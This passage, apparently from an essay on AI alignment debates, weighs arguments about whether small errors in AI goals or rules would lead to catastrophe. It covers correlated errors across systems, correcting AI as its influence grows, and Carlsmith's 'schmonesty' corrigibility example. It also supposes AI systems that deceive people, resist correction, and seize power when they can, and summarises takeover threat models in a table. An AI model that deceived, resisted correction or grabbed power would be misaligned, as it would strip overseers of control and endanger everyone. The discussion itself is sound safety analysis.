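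That insurance works only if no system can take the others' share. Suppose there are 50 systems, any one of which could seize everything, and each has a 5% chance of having a fatal goal. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one has such a goal is 92%. A pessimist could predict disaster even though 95% of the systems were harmless. But if all the systems come from the same training process, they may share their errors, and the chance could be much closer to 5%.

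The forecast also assumes that nobody corrects the AI's values in time. In the essay that Turner's review discusses, Grace argues that if AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them faster than their influence grows. The world already contains many agents whose aims conflict with the common good, such as some companies and political movements, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. She doesn't find it obvious that imperfect AI systems would be worse.

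Some participants in the discussion thought AI would be harder to correct than companies are. A system that was deceiving people would resist correction, and one that had not deceived anyone in training might start once people were using it. Another participant worried about a less dramatic failure, in which AI improves on the present but makes its remaining errors permanent, because people never get a comparable chance to correct them.

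### Willingness to accept correction

A corrigible AI is one that lets people shut it down or change its goals, even if its goals are flawed. If developers could build one, they might not need to give it values that were safe to optimise without limit. Steve Byrnes, a commenter whom Turner praises, suggests that an AI that respected people's wish to stay in control would ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct its mistakes even if its abilities grew very suddenly. Turner adds that its power would in effect become ours, so human values would still shape the future.

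Carlsmith thinks corrigibility may tolerate small errors better than long-term goals do. He pictures an AI that judges actions as well as outcomes. It rejects any action that involves lying rather than trying to minimise its total number of lies, so it would refuse to tell one lie now even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five later. It uses its concept of lying only to reject options, so it never searches for the option that scores highest by that concept.

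Carlsmith illustrates this with "schmonesty", an imaginary concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI that cared about schmonesty could still be safe if the two concepts agreed whenever a lie would help it gain power. People's ideas of honesty also differ in odd cases, and we can often trust each other anyway. Even the most schmonest possible action might be strange but unrelated to taking over the world.

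Carlsmith therefore separates the fragility of value from what he calls the fragility of corrigibility. This second claim is that an AI with slightly wrong rules for choosing actions will probably make a catastrophic grab for power in new situations, even if those rules produced identical behaviour in training. It too is a claim about almost all small errors. Carlsmith thinks it matters more than the claim about value, but he has seen no developed argument for it.

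A pessimist can reply that corrigibility is hard to instil. People will want AI systems that pursue some long-term results with determination, such as making money over ten years, and any rule against seizing power gets in the way of that. An AI that refuses to lie may look for a way to take over without lying. It may break the rule to gain power if it gives the rule too little weight, or become too cautious to be useful if it gives the rule too much. Its concept of lying might also stop working as intended once it came to understand the world in very different terms.

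Shah likewise wanted AI systems to help people as a personal assistant does, rather than work out human values and then optimise them. Wentworth replied that helping still requires some idea of what people want, and that nobody knows how to make that idea precise. Another participant had tried to specify the goal of fulfilling human requests and found that "fulfil", "human" and "request" were all hard to define.

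Most of these difficulties would remain even if the AI shared our exact concept of honesty. They make catastrophe more likely, but they are not evidence that small errors are fatal. Carlsmith accepts that the difficulties are real. He is most hopeful about AI systems of intermediate ability, because people can still test them and restrict their opportunities to seize power. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

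### The premise behind each argument

The arguments differ in the errors they concern as well as in how common those errors have to be.

| Argument | Premise it uses | Reading it needs | Distribution it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nearly aligned superintelligence will probably ruin the future | Most near-miss goals lose almost all value | Almost-all, or at least a clear majority | Errors that training produces |
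| Developers must verify an AI's goals | A fatal goal could pass every available test, and nobody can show that this is unlikely enough | Existential | None |
| Current techniques will lead to everyone's death | AI systems will want outcomes that leave no room for people | Almost-all, for goals that may match ours only in training | Errors that current techniques produce, including large ones |
| A near miss could be worse than extinction | Some near misses cause vast suffering | Existential, with a probability above a small threshold | Any that gives the worst errors enough probability |
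| An AI will take over if it can do so easily | Control gives it at least a small benefit | Neither | None |
| An AI will risk a difficult takeover | It places little value on a human-run future | Almost-all, judged by the AI's values | Differences between AI goals and the values that would guide a human-run future |
| AI that seems corrigible will seize power | Slightly wrong rules for choosing actions fail when power is available | Almost-all, for corrigibility | Errors in those rules that training produces |
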